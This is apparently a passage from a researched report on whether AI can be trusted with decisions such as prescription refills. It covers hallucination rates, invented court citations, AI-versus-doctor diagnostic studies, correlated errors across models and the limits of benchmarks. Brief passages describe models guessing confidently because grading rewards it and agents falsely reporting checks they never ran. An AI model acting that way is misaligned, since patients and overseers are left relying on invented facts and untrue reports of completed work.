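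True birthdays are hard to tell from false ones because birthdays follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from a limited number of examples, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday by reading about other people. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many errors this causes with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting is of a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, about 20% of birthday questions will concern people the model has never read about, so it should get at least about 20% of all birthday questions wrong. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, since it appears many times in the training data.

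Rarity does not explain every hallucination. Models often invent references to books and articles, even though published works usually appear in several places, such as library catalogues and their authors' web pages. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. A similar mismatch between the model and the task explains why DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, since it reads tokens rather than letters. A related model that spelled the word out step by step got the right answer, 1.

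The 2025 proof does not show that hallucination is inevitable in every AI system. It applies only to models that are well calibrated, as measured by δ. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. *Innovation* (2026) points out that under an earlier version of the theory, a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it makes a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The 2025 version defines errors as falsehoods, which is closer to the ordinary meaning.

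### Why further training does not stop the guessing

After pretraining, developers train models further to be more helpful and accurate, which reduces hallucination. Kalai and colleagues blame much of what remains on the way researchers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found only one that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

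They propose telling the model that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen level of confidence. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The figure of 2 in the 2025 preprint is a misprint.) A model that is 60% sure would score 0.6 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.6 on average if it guessed, so it should abstain and score 0. Under ordinary grading, the same guess would score 0.6 on average.

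The cut-offs for renewing a drug work the same way. When the harm weighs 99 times as much as the benefit, the 1% limit on risk corresponds to t = 0.99.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a peer-reviewed version of the paper, tested whether ordinary grading discourages a simple safeguard. The researchers put 4,326 factual questions to four models that were current in late 2025. With the safeguard, each model answered twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of all questions to 14%, but its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. Both also fell for the other three models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard in every case.

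Models also need to detect when they are likely to be wrong. When the instructions gave the penalty for an error as 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than a program would have scored by answering "I don't know" to everything.

The mathematics of guessing is sound, but it doesn't prove that grading is the main reason hallucination persists. Three of the four researchers were at OpenAI when they wrote the preprint. They attribute much of the problem to shared tests, but a developer can reward its own models for abstaining without waiting for those tests to change.

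### Current rates of factual error

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, tests what models can recall without search on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts one and an abstention scores nothing, so the net score runs from −100 to 100.

Its "hallucination rate" has an unusual denominator, which is the number of questions that the model did *not* answer correctly. It shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. The other figures here follow approximately from those four:

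| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 22% | 5% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of right and wrong answers | 24% | 7% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 69% | 11% |

One could truthfully report that Claude Fable 5.1 hallucinates 22%, 24% or 69% of the time. Which model is better depends on the cost of an error. If errors cost nothing, Claude leads by 68 points to 59. If each one costs 3 points, as it does at t = 0.75, Gemini leads by about 45 to 2. (Neither model was answering under that rule, so this shows only how their existing answers would score.)

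Abstentions lower a model's hallucination rate, so a model that knows little can still get a very low rate by declining to answer. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone. Scores also depend on the choice of questions. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores even though the models hadn't changed.

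The wording of a question can double the hallucination rate. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six mostly small, older models about things that do not exist. The models made something up 33.4% of the time when asked what an invented term meant, but wrongly accepted it as real only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. A refill system is therefore more likely to make something up if it asks a model what a misspelled drug does than if it first asks whether the drug exists. The models that were best at rejecting invented terms also tended to decline to answer more often about real ones.

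### Rates with a document or a professional task

Error rates are usually lower when the model has the relevant text in front of it. Vectara, a company that makes AI search software, ranks models by how often their summaries of a supplied document contain claims that the document does not support. In its May 2026 ranking, the best model made unsupported claims in 1.8% of summaries, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano in 3.1% and the older DeepSeek V3 in 6.1%. The test does not involve searching for the document. Vectara reports refusals separately, so a model that declines difficult documents can look more faithful to the source than it is.

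The 3.1% figure is the share of summaries that contain an error. If each summary made 20 claims and errors were independent, only about 0.16% of claims would be unsupported. For a refill, the rate per summary is more informative, because one invented test result can be enough to cause harm.

Refusals can also change which model looks best. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested how often five models invented software packages when given nearly 40,000 programming prompts each. As a share of all packages mentioned, invented ones ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. But as a share of all responses, GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate, 2.15%, because it refused almost a third of the prompts. Leaving out the refusals raises its rate to about 3.1%.

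Hallucination rates have been much higher on professional legal questions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found that legal research tools, which searched legal databases before answering, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. It counted refusals as incomplete answers and kept them in the total, which lowers the rate for a tool that often refuses.

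Magesh and colleagues tested older tools, so their figures probably overstate the rate for the best current ones. Newer tests of legal work are stricter. In one that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. Work can also fail that test for other reasons, so the pass rate doesn't measure hallucination alone.

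Hallucination is similarly hard to define in medicine. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, experts did not judge roughly 8% of red alerts safe and appropriate. That figure is not a hallucination rate, because advice can be bad even when the statements behind it are true.

### Invented cases in court

The best-documented harm from hallucination outside tests has been in court cases. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court asked about the decisions, the lawyers submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

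The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. He says it covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, usually fake citations, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. MPR News (2025) reported that it contained 206 cases in July 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 by late December. The legal data company Vaquill found 2,184 when it checked on 12 October 2026.

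The database gives no hallucination rate, because nobody knows how many court filings people wrote with AI or how many fake citations went unnoticed. The number of cases could rise even if models hallucinate less, because more people use AI or judges check more carefully. Of the 1,492 American cases, Vaquill counted 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers, of which only 116 had led to a professional sanction.

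Still, the cases show that invented sources can get past people whose job is to check them. Charlotin lists judges and an arbitrator among those who relied on hallucinated material. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it was based on authorities that did not exist. A person had signed every one of these documents, so a rule against letting AI act alone would not have prevented the errors. But the database does not include errors that lawyers caught before filing, so it cannot show how often review works.

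### Does hallucination rule out delegation?

Even if hallucinations are rare, there is a case against delegating decisions to AI. A nurse who is unsure of a dose may hesitate or ask a colleague, but a model can produce an invented dose as fluently as a real one. The errors are also unevenly spread. If models are weakest on facts that rarely appear in their training data, a system that handles prescription refills could do well on average and badly for patients with rare conditions. And because every clinic that uses the system runs the same model, one error about a drug could affect thousands of patients before anyone notices.

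Defenders reply that search, verification and abstention can make hallucination an ordinary kind of error, whose rate a hospital can measure and compare with its other risks. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that no model will ever answer every question correctly, but that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

*Search* helps most when the answer is written down somewhere and the tool finds it. The model can still misread the source, as the legal research tools did. When a search finds nothing useful, a model whose training rewarded guessing may guess anyway.

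*Verification* works well when a program can compare the model's statement with a record that the model cannot change. Software that looks up whether a cited case exists would have caught the invented decisions in *Mata*, but it would have had more trouble with the real decisions that the lawyers' filing misdescribed. False reports by agents are among the easier hallucinations to catch this way. If the model writes that it checked for drug interactions, the surrounding program can block the renewal unless its own log shows a completed search. This is much more reliable than asking the same model whether it did the check.

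*Abstention* has a price in unanswered cases. With the safeguard that compares two answers, GPT-5 answered only 56% of the questions instead of 93%, and a quarter of the answers it still gave were wrong. A model that makes the same mistake twice will pass that check. Gemini 4 Carbon's results suggest that newer models can do much better, though it too left more than a third of the questions without a right or wrong answer. A refill service can afford many abstentions if a doctor is available to take the cases, and far fewer if patients use it because they have no doctor. (Tests of whether models abstain in the right cases come later.)

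Hallucination rules out delegating some tasks to AI systems, but not all. It rules out tasks in which a false statement can take effect before an independent check, such as writing an open-ended legal opinion that a client acts on before anyone reviews it. The case against delegation is much weaker for prescription refills, where the system chooses from a fixed list of common drugs and most of the facts it needs are in a pharmacy record or the patient's answers. Whether the remaining errors are acceptable depends partly on how often people make mistakes in the same work.

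Doctronic could measure the error rate of its own refill service, which no public leaderboard can supply. It could take a random sample of renewals and compare each statement in the system's summary with the pharmacy record, the conversation and the log of completed searches. Utah could then set a limit on the share of renewals with at least one unsupported statement before letting the system send prescriptions itself. The sample should include extra cases with rare conditions or failed searches, since an average over routine refills could hide the errors that matter most.

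## AI error and human error on the same tasks

If Doctronic published its refill service's error rate, nobody could judge whether it was acceptable without a comparable rate for the doctors who would otherwise do the work. That rate is hard to get because clinics rarely pay a second doctor to check the first one's refills. Researchers know more about mistakes in diagnosis.

### How often doctors get a diagnosis wrong

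Hardeep Singh and colleagues (2014) estimated that doctors misdiagnose about 5% of American adults in outpatient care each year, or about 12 million people. They combined three earlier studies of patients' records, one each on general primary care, bowel cancer and lung cancer, and scaled the results up to the whole country.

David Newman-Toker and colleagues (2023) estimated how many Americans die or are permanently disabled each year because doctors miss a disease. For each of several dangerous diseases, such as stroke and sepsis, they multiplied the number of Americans who get it by the share of cases doctors miss, and then by the share of misses that end in death or permanent disability. They extended the estimate to all diseases and got about 795,000 people a year, with a plausible range of roughly 600,000 to 1 million. Doctors missed about 11% of cases of the dangerous diseases overall,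 but under 2% of heart attacks and over 60% of spinal abscesses.

According to *Framing diagnostic error*, Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated that 5.7% of American emergency visits involve a diagnostic error, and that 0.3% of patients suffer serious, preventable harm from one. This estimate is weaker than it looks because, as *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* points out, the overall figures extrapolate from four small studies, all outside the United States. The rate may be higher in hospital wards, where *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* found errors in 52 of 347 patients (15%) and major harm in five.

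The rates of 5% of adults in a year, 5.7% of visits and 11% of people with a dangerous disease have different denominators, so they can't be compared directly. Hindsight also affects the count, because a reviewer who knows that a patient turned out to have cancer will see early signs in the record that were easy to overlook at the time. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, a review of records from English general practices, therefore counts an error only if the doctor could have made the right diagnosis on the evidence then available. Most comparisons with AI are stricter and count any diagnosis that differs from the final one as wrong. A model that fails on 20% of test cases may therefore be no worse than doctors with an error rate of 5% in ordinary practice.

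### Professionals who disagree about the same case

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a way to detect error without knowing the right answer. They gave the same cases to different professionals at the same organisation and compared the results. At one insurance company, executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10% on the price of the same policy. The typical difference was 55%, so one might quote $9,500 and another $16,700. Nobody knows the ideal price, but at least one of those quotes must be far from it.

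When two people make the same yes-or-no decisions, their rate of disagreement sets a minimum for their average error rate. Suppose two doctors review the same 100 refill requests, each with one right answer, and disagree on 20. One of them must be wrong on each of those 20, so they average at least 10 mistakes each. They may have made many more, because they can also agree and both be wrong.

### Simple formulas against experts

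In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. The experts tried to predict things like students' grades and whether parolees would reoffend. In all but one study, the formula did at least as well as the experts. William Grove and colleagues (2000) later pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology. The formula was clearly better in nearly half and the clinicians in only eight, while the rest were roughly ties. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

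Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg built formulas that imitated 29 clinicians who used personality tests to distinguish psychosis from neurosis. On average, the formulas were slightly more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula weighed the test scores much as its clinician did, but the same way every time.

Meehl also described when a person should overrule a formula. If a man goes to the cinema most Fridays, a formula will predict that he will go this Friday, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The heart failure patient who sleeps in his armchair is a medical example. Experts tend to see more of these exceptions than there are, which may be why most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm made the results worse.

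This evidence only partly supports language models. The formulas used a few facts that people had already selected and measured. A language model reads free text, picks out the relevant facts itself, and may give different answers to the same case. It can notice a fact that a formula leaves out, such as the broken leg, but it lacks some of the consistency that made formulas hard to beat.

Bail decisions show how difficult it can be to compare an algorithm fairly with human judges, even when the algorithm is good. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand arrests in New York City to predict who would miss a court date. They estimated that using it could cut missed dates by about 25% without jailing more people, or jail about 42% fewer people without increasing missed dates.

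Like the economists who studied judges' overrides, the researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, using released defendants with similar records. But a judge may have released one man and jailed another with an identical record because the second man was drunk at his hearing. The records do not show this, so the algorithm would underestimate the risk of releasing him.

To check for this, they too compared lenient judges with strict ones. If lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80, the algorithm can pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judges' 90 to jail. That leaves 80 people, whose behaviour after release is known, to compare with the strict judges' 80. The algorithm still did better than the strict judges. The check assumes that both groups of judges saw similar defendants, and it can't show what would happen if the algorithm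 released people whom even the lenient judges jailed.

### Diagnosis by language models

The most quoted comparison between language models and doctors is a Microsoft study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025). It turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into interactive exercises. Participants read two or three sentences about a patient, then asked questions and ordered tests until they were ready to make a diagnosis. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, which uses one language model to simulate a panel of five doctors, was right in about 80% of cases, or 85.5% in its most accurate setting. The 21 doctors who took part averaged 19.9%, and the best of them reached 41%.

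The doctors were all generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and the researchers barred them from looking anything up because the cases are available online. Ordinarily, they would have consulted a reference work or a colleague and referred many of these patients to a specialist. The cases were also chosen for their difficulty and included no healthy people, so the study cannot show how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

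The scoring is better supported. A language model graded each answer against the correct diagnosis, and any grade below 4 out of 5 counted as an error. The grader was OpenAI's o3, which MAI-DxO also ran on, and this might have biased the grades in the system's favour. But doctors who regraded 112 answers disagreed with o3's grades on only five, and thought four of those five grades were too strict. All the researchers worked at Microsoft.

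Later studies gave doctors better conditions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 real requests from doctors for a specialist's advice. In a version updated in 2026, 101 American generalists wrote plans for some of these patients, sometimes with their usual references and sometimes with AI. The researchers, mostly at universities and hospitals, scored the plans against specialists' ratings of 4,249 possible actions. Doctors did better with AI than without it, but even with it they did worse than many AI systems alone. Access to references therefore does not close the gap between doctors and AI, at least on written cases. However, all the models did worse when the researchers changed details that should not have affected the advice, which is a form of noise.

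Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 model on real emergency patients in Boston, in a preprint titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. The journal Science published the work in April 2026 under a title without the word "superhuman". Medical Brief's *AI beats doctors in Harvard emergency triage diagnosis trial* gives the published results for 76 patients. From the notes available at triage, o1 gave the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, compared with 50% and 55% for the two doctors. It was ahead of the better doctor by about nine patients. With more information, o1 reached 82% and the doctors 70% to 79%, a difference that could be due to chance.

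Two other doctors graded the answers without knowing who had written them, and could rarely tell. But the two doctors compared with the AI were again generalists, since Fortune (2026) describes them as specialists in internal medicine. They worked from the written record without seeing the patients. An emergency doctor must also first decide who needs treatment now and who can wait, and a correct diagnosis is only part of that decision. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, thought the AI would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Most of the team came from universities and their hospitals, and one member was from Microsoft.

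*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AI in conditions closer to ordinary practice. Researchers from Google and the same Boston hospital had Google's chatbot, AMIE, interview 100 patients before their appointments at a primary care clinic. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the one in the patient's chart eight weeks later in 90% of cases. Graders who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly overall as those of the patients' own doctors, but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had examined their patients, which AMIE could not do. They had also received AMIE's conversation and list of diagnoses beforehand, so their results do not show how well they would have done alone.

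The better models now make fewer diagnostic errors than generalist doctors on written cases. There is much less evidence for patients whom someone has to look at, listen to or examine. Prescription refills fall somewhere between, because most of the information is written down, but the important change may not be.

### Hiring and judging

Software has screened job applicants for years, so hiring is one of the few administrative tasks with a large record of real outcomes. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by one company, pymetrics. Applicants play online games, and a model compares their play with that of people who already do the job. Pymetrics supplied the data but could not veto the results.

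Nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have performed, so the researchers could not count wrong rejections. Instead, they measured racial disparities under an American guideline that calls for scrutiny when one group's pass rate is less than 80% of the highest group's and the gap is unlikely to be chance. Across all positions combined, Black applicants' pass rate was 90% of white applicants', well within the guideline. But 10.6% of individual positions fell short of it for Black applicants.

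As a human comparison, the researchers cite an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. It found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. The comparison doesn't show that the software is worse, because the fictitious applicants were equally qualified by design, while the real ones may have differed in other ways, and because some of the 108 companies probably used software too.

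In law, people may disagree about what counts as an error. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025), of the University of Chicago, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. The judges were swayed by whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and hardly by precedent, while GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy. Which of them made fewer mistakes depends on whether you think a judge's job is only to apply the law as it stands or also to show mercy.

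### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars carry passengers without a human driver, so they are a case of full delegation. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles this way. Waymo estimates that they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury. The 95% reduction amounts to 55 crashes, which implies about 58 for human drivers and three for Waymo's cars.

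The human figures come from police records of ordinary passenger vehicles on similar streets, excluding freeways, and Waymo adjusts them for the districts where its cars drive most. They cover all drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. Waymo's cars could therefore beat the average by a wide margin and still have a smaller advantage, or none, over a sober and careful person in a new car. The average driver is probably the better comparison for a city deciding whether to allow the cars, since that is who they would replace.

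Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because the federal road safety agency estimates that people do not report 32% of them to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo produces the comparison itself, but it has to report its crashes to the agency, and outsiders can redo the calculation from the published reports. The distance driven is too short for a reliable comparison of deaths, because the US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, and human drivers would have caused only about three over this distance.

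No medical AI has evidence as good as Waymo's, which comes from millions of actual trips. Crashes are also hard to miss, whereas a wrong prescription refill may harm a patient weeks later, and the patient may never connect the harm to the refill.

### Rare but grave errors

An error rate counts every mistake equally, whether it delays a refill or kills a patient. Suppose doctors make 50 mistakes in 1,000 refills, and each one gives a patient one bad week. Software makes only 10 mistakes in the same number of refills. Nine of them also cause one bad week each, but the tenth puts someone in hospital, which is as bad as 100 bad weeks. The software's mistakes then do as much harm as 109 bad weeks, more than twice the doctors' total of 50, even though it makes a fifth as many.

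Wu and colleagues found that following the advice of the best system they tested could have led to severe harm in 2.9% of cases, compared with 24.6% for the worst. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to suggest an urgent test.

The researchers also found that doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice. That matters to a patient who has no doctor, but it is a poor reason for a clinic to replace a good doctor with a system that leaves severe harm possible in a quarter of its cases.

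### When everyone uses the same model

Errors also do more damage when they repeatedly affect the same people. Suppose 1,000 good applicants each apply to ten employers, and each employer independently rejects 10% of them by mistake. That makes 1,000 wrong rejections, an average of one per person. But the chance that all ten employers reject any given applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion, so practically everyone gets an interview somewhere.

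Now suppose all ten employers switch to one model that wrongly rejects only 5% of good applicants. Wrong rejections halve to 500, but all of them fall on the same 50 people. Those people cannot get an interview at any of the ten, and applying to more employers that use the model won't help.

Different AI models often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers that more than 350 models gave to test questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The rate expected by chance was a third, because each question had three wrong answers. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors overlapped, even when different companies had built them on different designs. As models improve,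 they may therefore make fewer errors but have a larger share of them in common.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) found something similar in *Monocultural Biases*, when they asked ten fairly small open models to choose between pairs of invented job applicants. The share of applicants rejected by all ten models rose from 5.6% before the later stages of training to 17.3% after them. Much of this increase may not be error, because the later training made the models better at recognising the more qualified applicant, and a weak applicant should lose to a strong one every time. But it also made them 3.6% less likely to pick older applicants. After this training, the share rejected by all ten models ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups.

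Bommasani and colleagues found the same pattern in real hiring. Of the applicants who tried for four positions through pymetrics, 10% failed at all four, compared with about 3% if each position had independently rejected the average share of applicants. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% failed at every one, which was also above chance. By contrast, the 108 companies in the earlier experiment behaved as if they chose independently. When the researchers ran a sample of applicants through 495 of pymetrics' models, though, each applicant passed at least 52, so the shared software shut none of them out completely. An unlucky applicant would have to apply more widely, perhaps to 25 positions instead of ten.

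*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) challenges the idea that a shared hiring model leaves more people out of work. If ten firms rank applicants identically and the first hires the top candidates, the second has to hire from those who remain. The firms fill the same number of jobs, so the model affects who is unemployed more than how many people are unemployed. This is a good argument about hiring, but it doesn't apply to prescriptions, because wrongly refusing one patient her thyroid drug doesn't make it available to someone else.

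In medicine, shared errors mainly affect second opinions. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared five AI systems with doctors on 150 primary care cases. All five systems got the main diagnosis wrong in eight cases, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. In seven of the eight, every doctor who answered was also wrong, so human review would not have helped much in those cases. Some of the cases may have been impossible to diagnose from the information given.

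Other models were more useful as a check on a single system. One of the five, Doctorina, missed 27 cases, and at least one of the general-purpose language models got 19 of those right. A clinic could therefore have a second model check the first and send disagreements to a doctor. But agreement between the two would not prove that the answer is right. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right when it would have made the same mistake.

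### What a small trial can prove

Doctors watched AMIE's 100 conversations over a video call, ready to step in if a patient was at risk, but never had to. That is encouraging, but a fairly dangerous system could have produced the same result.

If a system causes serious harm in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no harm in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no harm in 100 cases is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 3%, it is almost 5%. Statisticians usually rule out only rates that would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time, so after n cases without harm, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n.

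| Cases without serious harm | Highest rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% |
| 250 | About 1.2% |
| 500 | About 0.6% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% |

The 250 renewals that Doctronic must complete in each group of medicines could thus all go without harm even if the system seriously harmed one patient in 100 on average. Even 500 harm-free cases cannot rule out a serious-harm rate of 0.6%, or 600 people in every 100,000 refills. If doctors seriously harm one refill patient in 1,000, the software would need about 3,000 harm-free cases to show that it was no worse.

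The same arithmetic appears in research on driverless cars. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that such cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

The table applies only if later patients resemble those in the trial and someone notices every serious harm. AMIE's patients all spoke English, used a computer and had a single non-emergency complaint. The study excluded pregnant women and people with mental health complaints. The absence of serious harm in this group is weak evidence that the system is safe for other patients. Small trials are still worth running because they can expose a system that fails often. A system that seriously harmed one patient in ten would almost certainly harm at least one in a trial of 100.

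### Agreement with doctors is not accuracy

Companies often report their AI's rate of agreement with doctors, because that is much easier to measure than whether either was right. Suppose that 100 refill requests each have one right answer, renew or refuse, and that doctors get 90 of them right. An AI system that agrees with the doctors on 91 requests could have got anywhere from 81 to 99 right. It got 81 if the doctors were right in all nine disagreements, and 99 if they were wrong in all nine.

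An AI system scored against human decisions loses marks when it corrects a human mistake and gains them when it repeats one. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested seven language models on how urgently 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital needed care, and counted the duty doctor's choice as the right answer. The best models matched the doctors 61.7% of the time. Some of the remaining 38.3% were probably dangerous mistakes, but in others the doctor may have been wrong or the case may have been borderline. A larger sample would measure the agreement more precisely, but it would not show which disagreements were the models' mistakes.

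An AI's agreement with a doctor is more informative when a second doctor judges the same cases independently. If the two doctors agree with each other 95% of the time and the AI agrees with them 62% of the time, something is wrong with the AI. If the doctors agree with each other only 65% of the time, the AI is performing much like another doctor. Even then, all three could make the same mistakes. To detect those, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion at the time, such as a later blood test or hospital admission. Nolla's acne app has to reach 95% agreement with physicians to move up a stage in Utah, and it could do that even if its patients' acne didn't improve.

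## Whether capability benchmarks measure judgement

Most tests of AI systems measure something convenient in place of something harder to observe. A test of a medical system, for example, may count how often it agrees with physicians, because finding out whether a patient's acne has cleared up takes months. A *benchmark* is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, and AI companies publish benchmark scores with nearly every model they release. People who favour delegating decisions to AI systems cite these scores as evidence that the systems are fit to decide. Critics answer that a system can score well and still lack judgement, because it cannot weigh considerations that no rule ranks, see that a question is wrongly framed or tell when it should not act.

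### Construct validity

Researchers cannot measure a model's reasoning directly, the way they can measure a person's height. Psychologists have the same difficulty with intelligence and anxiety, so they write a test and then have to show that it measures what they say it measures. The degree to which it does is called *construct validity*.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks, which it traces to a 1955 article by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, the psychologist who compared experts with formulas. Tests of the same ability should give similar results, and tests of different abilities should not agree as closely. The simplest mathematical model behind these checks treats each score as a sum:

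score = (how strongly the test depends on the ability × how much of the ability the model has) + error

If three mathematics tests rank 20 models in much the same order, they probably measure a shared ability. But if a French history test also ranks the models in that order, the ability may be general rather than mathematical. The rankings from a good set of judgement tests would therefore have to match one another more closely than each matches the ranking from a knowledge test.

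Few benchmarks come with evidence of this kind. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 81% scored at least some answers by exact match with a set answer, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Just over half of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

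One of the review's examples is a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model can do well on it and still fail when the numbers get bigger. The review itself is not very precise. When two reviewers read the same article, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024, and some newer benchmarks are much closer to real work.

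### What an exam question leaves out

An exam might present the man with heart failure who mentions sleeping in his armchair as a 70-year-old who gets breathless lying flat, and ask which of five explanations is most likely. The question's writer has already done much of the doctor's work by noticing that the armchair mattered and leaving out everything else the man talked about. The writer has also supplied every fact needed for the answer, whereas a doctor in the clinic would still have to ask the man whether he is breathless.

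The exam only requires a candidate to choose an explanation. The doctor also has to weigh the danger of renewing the drug against the danger of interrupting it, and perhaps against the patient's wish not to travel to an appointment. The exam has an answer key, but the doctor may never learn whether she was right. A candidate also gets no marks for saying that someone should examine the man first, because all five options are explanations.

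A test of judgement would therefore have to include problems that the system must notice for itself, missing information, conflicting aims and the option not to act, and it would have no answer key. No existing benchmark meets all five conditions, but several meet two or three.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of AI agents is the 50% time horizon from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needed. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which that chance is 50%. It does not measure how long the agent can work,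 since agents usually finish much faster than people.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of only about three. An 80% success rate would be far too low for a hospital. METR publishes no 99% horizon, but the other two can be used to make a rough estimate. Moving from 50% to 80% raises the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1 and shortens the task by a factor of about five. On METR's curve, every fourfold rise in the odds shortens the task by the same factor. Getting from 1:1 to 99:1 takes a little over three such steps, so the 99% horizon would be about four minutes.

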